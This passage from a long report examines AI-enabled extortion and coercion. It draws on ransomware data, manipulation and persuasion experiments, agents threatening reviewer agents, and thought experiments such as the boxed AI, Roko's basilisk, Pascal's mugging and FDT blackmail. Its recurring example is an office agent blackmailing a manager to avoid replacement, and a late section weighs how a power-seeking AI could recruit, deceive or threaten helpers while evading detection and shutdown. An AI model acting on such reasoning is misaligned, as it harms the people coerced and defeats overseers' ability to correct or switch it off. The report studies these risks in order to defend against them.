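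We can't calculate how often gangs keep their word after a victim pays, because only broken promises become news. LockBit's case is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because keeping a file isn't the same as publishing it. Even when a gang keeps its word, paying usually doesn't remove any legal duty to tell regulators and customers about the theft.

### Has AI increased extortion?

There is good evidence that criminals are using AI more, and for harder tasks. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Anthropic's models to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Anthropic classed 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first half of that period and 56% in the second. However,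 Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail about, and a list of banned accounts can't show how many attacks succeeded or how many would have happened without AI.

The number of victims has also risen. Four companies counted between 2,627 and 2,894 ransomware victims or attacks in the third quarter of 2026, and the two that compared this with a year earlier found increases of 50% and 61%. Most such counts rely on the gangs' own claims, and the organisations concerned had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks counted by Comparitech, a technology research firm. Gangs also mainly list victims who haven't paid, so a lower payment rate lengthens the list even if the number of attacks stays the same. By Coveware's figures, this effect would account for an increase of only about 4% over the year.

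AI is one possible explanation for the rest, but there are others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports Nord Security's view that the market was recovering after police broke up several large gangs. The Gentlemen's founder was also luring experienced criminals away from a rival by letting them keep 90% of each ransom. And many gangs had stopped encrypting data and only stole it, which is quicker and lets them attack more victims at once.

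The FBI's figures don't show a sudden rise in extortion when AI agents improved. Extortion complaints rose by 79% in 2024 but by only 3% in 2025, when reported losses fell by 14%. The bureau did not record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024, so its new category for them can't yet show a trend.

Nor is there much sign that victims have become easier to frighten. Chainalysis first counted $813 million in ransomware payments for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, although claimed attacks grew by 50%. That means the average claimed attack brought in about a third less. (Later discoveries raised the 2024 total to $892 million, and Chainalysis expects a similar revision for 2025.)

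If AI had made extortion easier to carry out but no more persuasive, we would expect more attacks with a lower return on each. We would expect the same if gangs had saved effort by no longer encrypting victims' data while victims learned not to trust them. Incident-response companies could help to separate these explanations by recording which attackers used AI and comparing how many victims each attacked and how many paid.

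The case that AI has created new victims is stronger for fabricated sexual images, because the criminal no longer needs a real one. Without AI, criminals might still have threatened some of these victims by falsely claiming to have a compromising picture, but a teenager who had never taken one could have dismissed that claim more easily than a realistic fake picture of himself.

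## Are threats more effective than other forms of AI influence?

Threats worked less well than arguments or lies in the one large experiment that compared them directly, but both sides in that experiment were AI agents. Experiments on people have measured how well AI systems argue, manipulate and plead, but none has shown whether the same systems would be more effective if they threatened someone with real harm.

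### Does more manipulation mean more influence?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro model could steer people, using 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Each participant first gave a view on a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of these people, the instructions also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. For the other half, the instructions specified no tactics but told it not to deceive anyone.

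The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many of the people who started on the other side switched to the favoured one. It also shows how many participants committed what they thought was real money by donating to a campaign group, investing a bonus or paying for a trial of the supplement.

| Topic | Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
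| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. On public policy, it changed opinions and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. On health, it had no clear effect on behaviour, perhaps because the model's safety training made its arguments dull and repetitive, or because the cards in that experiment were unusually convincing.

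Telling the model to manipulate people added little to its influence. The instruction did increase its use of manipulative tactics, from 8.8% to 30.3% of replies in the policy conversations, where the researchers counted them. But across the three topics, the instruction increased the model's effect on beliefs in three of six comparisons and its effect on behaviour in none of six.

Fear seems to have been one of the less effective tactics. People were less likely to adopt the model's position or act on it when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it had disparaged some other group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The model may also have appealed to fear because people were already resisting.

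A difference in the messages studied may explain why this result seems to conflict with Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that frightening health messages have a modest effect. Health campaigns usually describe real dangers and recommend something that helps, whereas Akbulut's team counted only appeals that exaggerated or invented a danger.

A second study also found no link between the amount of manipulation and its success. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness or investing. Some chatbots had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on them. The researchers scored the conversations using four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, but the scores did not predict how far people's beliefs moved.

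In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, which announces Google DeepMind's study, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The study did not test threats, because the researchers define coercion as separate from manipulation.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

The experiments in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* come closer to open pressure. The researchers first said goodbye 1,200 times to chatbots on six apps, most of which sell friendship or romance. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were attempts to manipulate the user into staying. The sixth, a wellness app, produced none.

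They then had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages copied from the apps, and participants could leave or keep talking. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app and to criticise it to others.

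| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Average time people stayed | Negative reactions among those who wrote back | Intention to quit the app | Intention to criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | – | 46 | 35 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 4% | 43 | 36 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 33% | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 11% | 60 | 52 |
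| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 6% | 48 | 39 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 21% | 70 | 62 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did, though not because they enjoyed it. The hint worked by making them curious. The more forceful replies made some of them angry, and anger led them to write more messages but not to stay noticeably longer. Many were just telling the chatbot off; one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

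The pretend grab was the closest thing to coercion in the experiment. It kept people for less time than the hint and made readers much more willing to abandon the app and complain about it. The hint had no measurable effect of this kind, although readers recognised it as manipulative. If the same pattern applies to real threats, an AI agent would be more likely to keep someone's cooperation by making her curious than by frightening her. But the chatbot couldn't actually stop anyone from leaving, so people had nothing to lose by refusing.

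### How much can an AI achieve by arguing?

Three large British studies show how much AI systems can influence people by argument. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with 76,977 people about 707 political issues. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

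Tailoring the argument to someone's views and background hardly helped, never adding more than one point on average. Blackmail, however, depends on personal information, because the blackmailer needs a secret to threaten to reveal. The office agent's access to the insurance manager's mail would therefore help its threats much more than its arguments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in written conversations. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p, over three times as much.

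The models' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words a reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed a model down and shortened its replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a speaker had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that speaker's claims that were false.

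When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's average effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A threat can also stop working, but it lasts for as long as the threatener keeps the power to carry it out, whatever the target has come to believe.

### Changing minds and getting action

Someone who makes a threat usually wants to change what a person does, not what they think, so the most useful comparison is with experiments that measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

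The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign, with a gain of 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the other strategies got the most signatures, with a gain of 23.7 points. The models changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but mostly got signatures from people who already did.

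This suggests that AI persuasion is better at getting people to act on what they already want than at getting them to do something they oppose. The actions also required little effort, and the people had agreed to take part in a paid survey. The insurance manager wants to replace the office agent and would lose her bonus if she kept the agent, so the petition experiments give little reason to think a conversation would change her decision.

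### When AI agents threaten each other

Smith and colleagues directly compared threats with other methods of influence. In three kinds of task, one AI agent asked a second agent, the reviewer, to approve something the reviewer had good grounds to reject. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the reviewers' decisions with those in runs where the first agent made an ordinary request. Six models played the first agent and three played the reviewer.

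| Review task | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a proposal against data protection rules | +16 points | +37 points | −1 point |
| Reviewing code with a security flaw | +27 points | +31 points | +14 points |
| Checking a research report against its original plan | +10 points | +14 points | +9 points |
| All three | +19 points | +31 points | +6 points |

These figures are changes in the approval rate, and they include runs in which the agent refused to use the method. Refusals lowered the figure for coercion a lot, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the runs in which the researchers told it to coerce. Among runs in which the agent used its assigned method without breaking other instructions, coercion raised approval by 15 points, persuasion by 18 and deception by 36. But those runs weren't a random sample. A statistical estimate based on every run is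 that making a threat raised approval by 9.5 points, and perhaps by as little as 6.

Even that may overstate the effect of the threats, because agents nearly always argued as well. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 each won approval in 18% of their coercion runs, although Opus almost never threatened a reviewer and Kimi made threats in 98% of its runs. When reviewers approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as their reason. The arguments may have convinced them, or may have given them a respectable excuse for giving in, much as the manager could tell her colleagues that the rival product was too expensive.

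Reviewers were more open about threats when they said no. They named the coercion in 80% of rejections that followed a threat, and in 77% they said it did not affect their assessment.

The comparison with persuasion is imperfect because agents told to persuade honestly made false claims in 57% of runs, although removing those runs hardly changed the result. The influencing agents could also keep trying after a rejection, whereas an ordinary request ended at the reviewer's first decision, so some of the gain from every method may have come from persistence.

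### Winning the slot or losing the meeting

In another test, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. Smith and colleagues scored the influencing agent 1 for getting its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable compromise, and 0 for a bad slot or no meeting.

| Method | Got its preferred slot | No deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair negotiation | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
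| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

The agent that made threats got its preferred meeting slot about twenty times as often as the agent that negotiated fairly, but nearly half of its talks ended with no meeting. Its average score was only slightly higher than that of the fair agent, which nearly always settled for a compromise.

These results don't show that coercion beat persuasion. The researchers forbade the coercing agents to concede and, through an oversight, stopped their talks after eight turns instead of twelve. Every failed negotiation in that group ended at the limit, so some might have succeeded with more turns. The outcome also depended heavily on which model was being threatened. Gemma 4 accepted the threatening agent's preferred slot in 79% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 13% and usually held out until the turn limit.

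### Why threats might do worse

A threat reveals that the speaker is willing to hurt the listener, so the listener knows she needs protection. She can look for help, question whatever else the speaker tells her and plan how to remove the speaker's leverage. If she hears a misleading argument instead, she may accept it without suspecting bad intentions. The AI reviewers' behaviour fits this explanation, since they usually recognised coercion and set it aside but often accepted false claims.

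Threats can also provoke refusal through reactance, because a person who gives in to a threat knows that she didn't make up her own mind. Someone who has been persuaded can feel that she did, so an honest argument should add little or nothing to *r*, the value she places on not yielding.

A written threat is also easier to report than a long conversation that misleads with facts, because anyone who reads the threat can see what is wrong with it. After the companion chatbot experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of the bot's farewell on Reddit, where other people compared it to possessive former partners. Complaints like these embarrass an app company. If an agent is trying to avoid being replaced, a single report to the right person could get it replaced.

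Finally, an argument needs a willing listener but not the leverage, credibility and assurance that a threat requires. An agent can therefore present the same facts to millions of people without knowing a secret about any of them.

### When threats might do better

Threats have the advantage when the target has good reason to say no. The office agent can truthfully tell the manager that the rival product costs more, but she may already know that and still want it. The agent's threat to reveal her expense claims could work without changing her mind about the product.

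A threat based on real leverage can also still work after the target checks it. Deception works best when the target can't verify what she hears, as the AI reviewers often couldn't. If the agent falsely tells the manager that the legal department has forbidden the change, she can discover the lie with one phone call. But if it threatens to send her real expense claims to the directors, checking only confirms that the claims exist.

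Threats also have the advantage of being harder to ignore. In the debating experiments, the researchers paid people to take part, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside a survey, most people can ignore a chatbot that wants to discuss politics, but the manager can't safely ignore a message from an AI agent that has read her mail, and she may decide what to do within minutes.

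The best method also depends on the threatener's purpose. A companion app needs its users to come back, so angering them hurts its business. A criminal who wants one payment from a stranger doesn't care whether the victim hates him afterwards. Like the Cl0p gang, he may also be content with a success rate that would count as a failure in an experiment.

An agent may be able to combine threats with persuasion. It could argue first and threaten only if that failed, or offer a reason to comply along with the threat, so that the target could give in without admitting that the threat was why. But once the agent has made a threat, the target may trust its earlier arguments less, and the agent can't easily go back to being a helpful adviser.

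### Would people react as the AI agents did?

The AI reviewers had less to fear for themselves than a person would, because they had no salary, secrets or family. They also had to judge each request against a written document, which made it easier to dismiss a threat as irrelevant. A human reviewer might agree that a threat had nothing to do with the quality of the code and still approve the request to save her job.

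The agents also seem to have lacked the anger and resentment that lead people to reject bargains. They never rejected a request because of the coercion itself, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added that approving under pressure would be a failure. The AI results may therefore leave out a strong reason to give in and a strong reason to refuse, and we can't tell which would matter more. The extortion games suggest that people may resist a machine less when they know it is one, but those players had only small sums at stake.

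The finding about deception is more likely to apply to humans, because people in the British experiments were also bad at spotting false claims. But a human reviewer could phone a colleague, ask for proof or put off the decision until the next day, while the AI reviewers had to decide within eight turns.

Smith and colleagues point out that their review tasks assumed a badly designed workplace, in which the agent asking for approval could punish the agent reviewing its request. They don't think this is especially realistic for high-stakes work. A human reviewer whom the requester couldn't punish would have even less reason than these models to give in to a threat, but could still believe a lie.

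## Could a future AI coerce people by threat alone?

A threat usually needs leverage, such as a secret or control of someone's job. In three thought experiments from internet discussions between 2007 and 2010, the threatener has only a claim about what it could do. In the first two, a powerful AI threatens people. In the third, the threatener is a stranger in the street, and the victim most at risk may be an AI. These thought experiments led to a dispute, still unresolved in 2026, about whether it is rational to refuse a threat on principle when giving in would leave the victim better off.

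### The boxed AI

One proposal for controlling a dangerous AI is to "box" it by running it on an isolated computer that can only exchange text with a human keeper. Stuart Armstrong's story *The AI in a box boxes you* appeared in February 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In it, the AI threatens to create several million conscious copies of its keeper, Dave, and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out.

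Dave may not care about copies. The AI therefore adds that each copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and have the same experiences since, and that it will torture only the copies that refuse. It then asks how sure he is that he is outside the box. If there are a million copies and one original, and Dave has no way to tell which he is, the chance that he is the original seems to be about one in a million. The argument needs four premises:

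1. The AI can make conscious copies that can't tell themselves apart from Dave.
2. Dave should think he is equally likely to be any of the copies or the original.
3. The AI will torture the copies that refuse and spare those that agree.
4. Avoiding this torture matters more than whatever the AI would do once free.

The first premise is doubtful if the AI knows Dave only from what he has typed. The AI would also need enough computing power to run millions of minds at once. Its keepers could weaken the threat in advance by limiting its hardware and never giving it a scan of anyone's brain. But the copies might not have to be accurate, because a crude simulation that wrongly believed it was Dave would have the same reason to worry.

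Philosophers dispute the second premise. Adam Elga defended a similar principle in 2004 with a story about Dr Evil, who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, since he may be the duplicate. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse uncertainty with risk. Having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing that the odds are even, as you do with a fair coin. Weatherson also argues that such principles lead to incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases.

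The third premise is weak in the same way as most threats, because the AI gains nothing by torturing anyone after Dave has refused. If he is the original, he can also switch it off and end any torture in progress. The AI could answer that it will torture copies later if it ever escapes by another route, but Dave would have only its word for that. And if it really can simulate him, it can find out beforehand whether he would respond by switching it off, which would make the threat pointless.

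The fourth premise is hardest to defend if Dave cares about other people. The copies are hostages, and several million of them suffering for a thousand years each adds up to several billion years of torture. But to save them he would have to release a system that has just shown it is willing to torture millions, and that could make many more copies if it had more computers.

### Roko's basilisk

According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested in July 2010 that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their disposable income to reducing it. The prospect of punishment would make people give more now, which would bring a good AI into existence sooner. The argument is called Roko's basilisk after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument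 would supposedly put someone in danger. Roko was arguing against building an AI that reasoned this way.

An AI can't change the past by punishing people for it, so Roko relied on an unusual view of rational choice. Suppose Alice lives now, Bob will exist later, and Alice has an exact copy of Bob's program. If she can see that he will punish her for not leaving him money, she has a reason to leave it, even though he has never sent her a message. But if Bob chooses only by what his actions will cause, she can see that he won't punish her, because by then she will already have decided. Roko therefore needed an AI that would follow through anyway. He drew on a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, in which agents consider how their decisions are correlated with each other's as well as what those decisions cause.

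| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| A powerful AI will want people to have helped create it | Other possible AIs might punish people for the same help |
| It will punish those who didn't help | Punishment uses resources and can't change what they did |
| People now can predict its conduct in detail | Nobody knows enough about an AI that doesn't exist |
| People who foresee the punishment will give in | They can ignore such threats, which removes the reason to make them |
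| An AI with humanity's values would do this | Torture and blackmail conflict with those values |

The second and third premises are the weakest. Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that any AI in this position would want people to believe in the punishment but would prefer not to carry it out. A person could rule out such a bluff only by knowing the AI's reasoning extremely well, and Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth could learn that much about a future AI even by trying. In the terms used earlier, *p* is close to zero. The basilisk also fails Nozick's condition that the coercer communicate a claim to the target, because only Roko communicated anything.

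Roko wrote that the argument had given someone at Yudkowsky's research institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years, but the ban mainly made the basilisk famous. Many outsiders took the ban to mean that the forum's users believed the argument, though they had generally rejected it. Yudkowsky later said he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had worried that some variant might be dangerous.

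### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described a different kind of threat by someone who shows no means of carrying it out in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for huge numbers, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

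Most people would ignore the stranger, but someone who multiplies every harm by its probability may find the threat harder to dismiss. One formal version of Occam's razor assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that take more information to describe. 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to describe, so adding arrows increases the harm much faster than it lowers the probability. Even if the chance that the stranger is telling the truth were a decimal point followed by millions of zeros and then a 1, the expected number of deaths would still be unimaginably large.

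For the argument to work, paying must make the deaths less likely. Some readers replied that the stranger might just as well kill people because someone had paid him. A similar reply works against Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, since some other god might reward only atheists. Yudkowsky accepted that answer to the Wager but pointed out that here the probability of the deaths would have to be exactly the same whether or not the person paid. If refusing raised it by even the tiniest ordinary fraction, the threatened harm is so large that the added risk would outweigh five dollars.

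The argument also assumes that the probability doesn't fall in proportion as the number of victims rises. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that it should, because very few people could ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that this "leverage penalty" could make someone refuse to believe they were in such a position even when there was good evidence for it.

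A third assumption is that every harm counts in full, however improbable. An agent can escape the mugging if it limits how bad it considers any outcome, or if it ignores very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends ignoring them on the grounds that they violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but concedes that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Yudkowsky had no solution that satisfied him, but wrote that he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over the money.

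*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with the mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. The mugger threatens to shoot Pascal but has forgotten his gun, so he makes an offer instead. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and would keep any promise, however generous. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days and give up one, so he hands over the wallet.

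Pascal's mistake may have been to name a single probability for any promise before hearing its size. He had been more careful earlier, giving the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. If Pascal had kept lowering the probability at least as fast as the reward grew, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations of expected utility.

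*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* observes that a policy of refusing all threats would protect someone from Yudkowsky's mugger but not from Bostrom's, who offers a trade. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about people threatening an AI, rather than an AI threatening people. An AI that followed the calculation literally might give in to anyone who made up a big enough number, because it would lack the human instinct to treat the threat as a joke.

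### Mechanical blackmail

A policy of refusal matters more when the threat is real. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that, once running, will publish the information unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Even she can't stop it. She predicts people's decisions perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

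The program solves the blackmailer's problems with credibility and assurance because the harm will certainly follow a refusal and certainly won't follow a payment. So *p* is 1 and *q* is 0. By the inequality used earlier, a victim who has received the demand should pay, since $1,000,000 is far more than $1,000. The victim should also pay under both standard theories of rational choice. In causal decision theory, people should choose the act with the best expected effects, and in evidential decision theory, they should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. However, a blackmailer who knows that someone follows either theory also knows that it is safe to blackmail them.

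Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a fixed procedure, like a calculator's answer to a sum. Anyone who predicts the decision accurately is in effect working out the same answer. An FDT agent therefore reasons that if she pays, the blackmailer will have foreseen it and started the blackmail program, whereas if she refuses, the blackmailer will have foreseen that and left her alone. She prefers to be left alone, so she refuses, and no demand arrives.

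Real predictions can be wrong. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for someone who will pay.

| | Always pays | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the demand | 100% | 0.09% |
| Loss after getting it | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss before the prediction | $1,000 | $900 |

The FDT agent therefore refuses even while holding the letter, although she knows the refusal will cost her $1,000,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, the two policies cost the same, and above that she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, presumably a slip for 0.11%, which makes the expected loss from refusing $1,100.)

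We can apply the same test to other threats. A policy of refusal is worthwhile when the share of threats that someone known to refuse would still receive is smaller than the loss from complying divided by the loss from refusing. In mechanical blackmail, that share has to be below one in 1,000. For the insurance manager in the earlier example, complying had an expected cost of $25,000 and refusing one of $30,000, so she would benefit from a policy of refusal even if it prevented only slightly more than a sixth of the threats she would otherwise face.

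The policy doesn't prevent threats from someone who doesn't care which targets will pay. Someone who can send a million identical messages at almost no cost has little reason to leave out the people who will refuse. An AI agent that reads its targets' mail is more like the blackmailer in the example, because it can choose its victims by how they are likely to respond.

### Is refusal just a loss?

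In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reduces the payment to one dollar. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay the dollar once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible. You know you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't protect you later. Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks it would be insane not to pay. He writes that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", because you have already received the demand, even if someone who would refuse might have avoided it.

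William MacAskill makes a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a case without a blackmailer. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. Under FDT, you should take the box with the bomb, because if you were the sort of person who took the left box, she would almost certainly have put no bomb in it. MacAskill thinks a decision theory must at least recommend the better option when people know exactly what each option will bring.

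One defender, replying beneath MacAskill's essay, argues that a decision problem should include how the person came to face it, and that we should judge her policy by the probabilities that held before she saw anything. By that standard, always taking the left-hand box carries a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death, while always taking the right-hand box costs $100 every time. The first policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their conclusions look odd, but they point out that a victim who made an exception on receiving the letter would be a tempting target, because an accurate predictor would foresee the exception.

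The disagreement is partly about whether to evaluate acts or dispositions. Schwarz accepts that people known to refuse blackmail will get fewer demands, and that someone designing an agent should take this into account. MacAskill similarly argues that a disposition to refuse can be the right one to have even if it leads to the wrong act. Neither philosopher thinks this makes it rational for someone to refuse once they are blackmailed. Schwarz also concedes that he and his opponents can't settle the matter from premises they share.

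Schwarz suggests another way to build an agent that resists blackmail, by giving it some pride. If a victim would rather be exposed than submit, refusing is the better choice even under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. This is the effect of *r*, the value a target places on not yielding. A person can have such pride without any theory about predictors.

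FDT may also give less protection than its defenders hope. MacAskill notes that someone can predict a choice without reproducing the reasoning behind it, for instance by knowing which country a person comes from and how people from there usually choose. If the office agent threatens the manager because most managers with padded expenses give in, its forecast doesn't depend on how she reasons. On MacAskill's reading, this would count as a mere statistical link under FDT, and she should do whatever leaves her best off, which may be to give in. Applying FDT also requires imagining that a mathematical procedure gives an answer it does not in fact give. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what else would then be different.

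The debate over functional decision theory remains unresolved. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that the theory is too vague to recommend anything and that its supposed recommendations are implausible. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) calls the debate an impasse and proposes treating the theory as an account of commitment, which seems the most useful reading here. Most people would agree that it can help to commit in advance to refusing threats. They disagree about whether someone who has not made that commitment should act as if she had.

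The practical answer for Dave is much the same on either view. Before the AI is running, his employer can decide that any threat will lead to its shutdown, and give the off switch to someone who will follow that rule. The AI would then have good reason not to threaten Dave, and he wouldn't have to settle the philosophical question while several million copies of himself were supposedly at stake.

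### Would a capable AI bother with threats?

An AI trying to gain power against people's wishes might need human helpers, at least at first, to do physical work, open accounts or leave a door unlocked. In a 2008 essay on AI risk, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that needs a laboratory task done and finds someone online it can pay, blackmail or fool into doing it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a similar list in 2022 that included threats, deception and sincere promises to treat helpers well once AIs were in charge. Neither writer claimed that threats would be the main method.

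Threatening people could be much cheaper for an AI than paying them because, as Schelling observed, a promise costs its maker something when it succeeds and a threat does not. An AI that offered 1,000 helpers $10,000 each would owe $10 million if they all did the work. If it threatened them instead and they all complied, it would owe nothing. An AI that could predict people as well as the mechanical blackmailer would threaten only those who would give in, so it would hardly ever have to carry out a threat. It could also threaten the people it most needed and could least easily bribe, such as a security officer who thinks the AI is dangerous and has no interest in its money. Once a helper had broken the law for it, the AI would also have new leverage over him.

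The best argument on the other side is that threats are hard to keep secret. Suppose each person the AI threatens has a 2% chance of telling someone who can act on it. If the AI threatens 50 people, and they decide independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will tell. A single report could end the whole attempt if it led the AI's developers to shut it down. The AI could instead hire people through what looks like an ordinary company, and someone paid for a dull job would have nothing to report. It would need money to pay them, but a very capable AI could probably earn or steal some.

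Others have thought that a boxed superintelligence could persuade its keeper to free it by argument alone, a view LessWrong describes. Yudkowsky tested this in five role-playing games. He played the AI, and volunteers who had approached him played the keeper and had to listen for at least two hours. Another researcher, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games. Both men talked their way out in some of their games. Yudkowsky hasn't published his conversations, so we can't tell whether he relied on reasons, tricks or threats. The games also differ from a real case because opening the box puts nobody in danger.

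The experiments described earlier also suggest that deceit would work better than threats, at least for AI systems like today's. Open argument mostly got people to act when they already agreed, so an AI that wanted help from a determined opponent might do better to hide the work's purpose.

This suggests that a capable AI would mostly pay and deceive people while it still had to hide, and would save threats for the few it couldn't recruit in other ways. Threats would make more sense if it came to control something that people couldn't quickly take back, such as a country's electricity supply. Secrecy would then matter less, and it could demand only that nobody switch it off. This is deterrence, which is easier than making people act. It could back up the demand by cutting the power to one town, without needing an argument about simulated copies or punishment in the distant future.

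## What makes threats fail?

The insurance manager gives in to the office agent only if (*p* − *q*)*H* is greater than *c* + *r*. Her firm can therefore make the threat fail by limiting what the agent can reveal, checking whether the threat is real, refusing on principle, or making it easier for her to ask for help. Much of the evidence for these defences comes from kidnapping and ransomware, because few people have yet faced a threat from an AI agent.

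### Limiting what an agent can read and send

To threaten the manager, the office agent must be able to read the manager's mail and write to the directors, so taking away either permission removes its leverage. An agent that books meetings may need only the calendar, and one that drafts letters doesn't need permission to send them. If a colleague must approve every message to the directors, the agent can still threaten the manager but can't carry out the threat alone.

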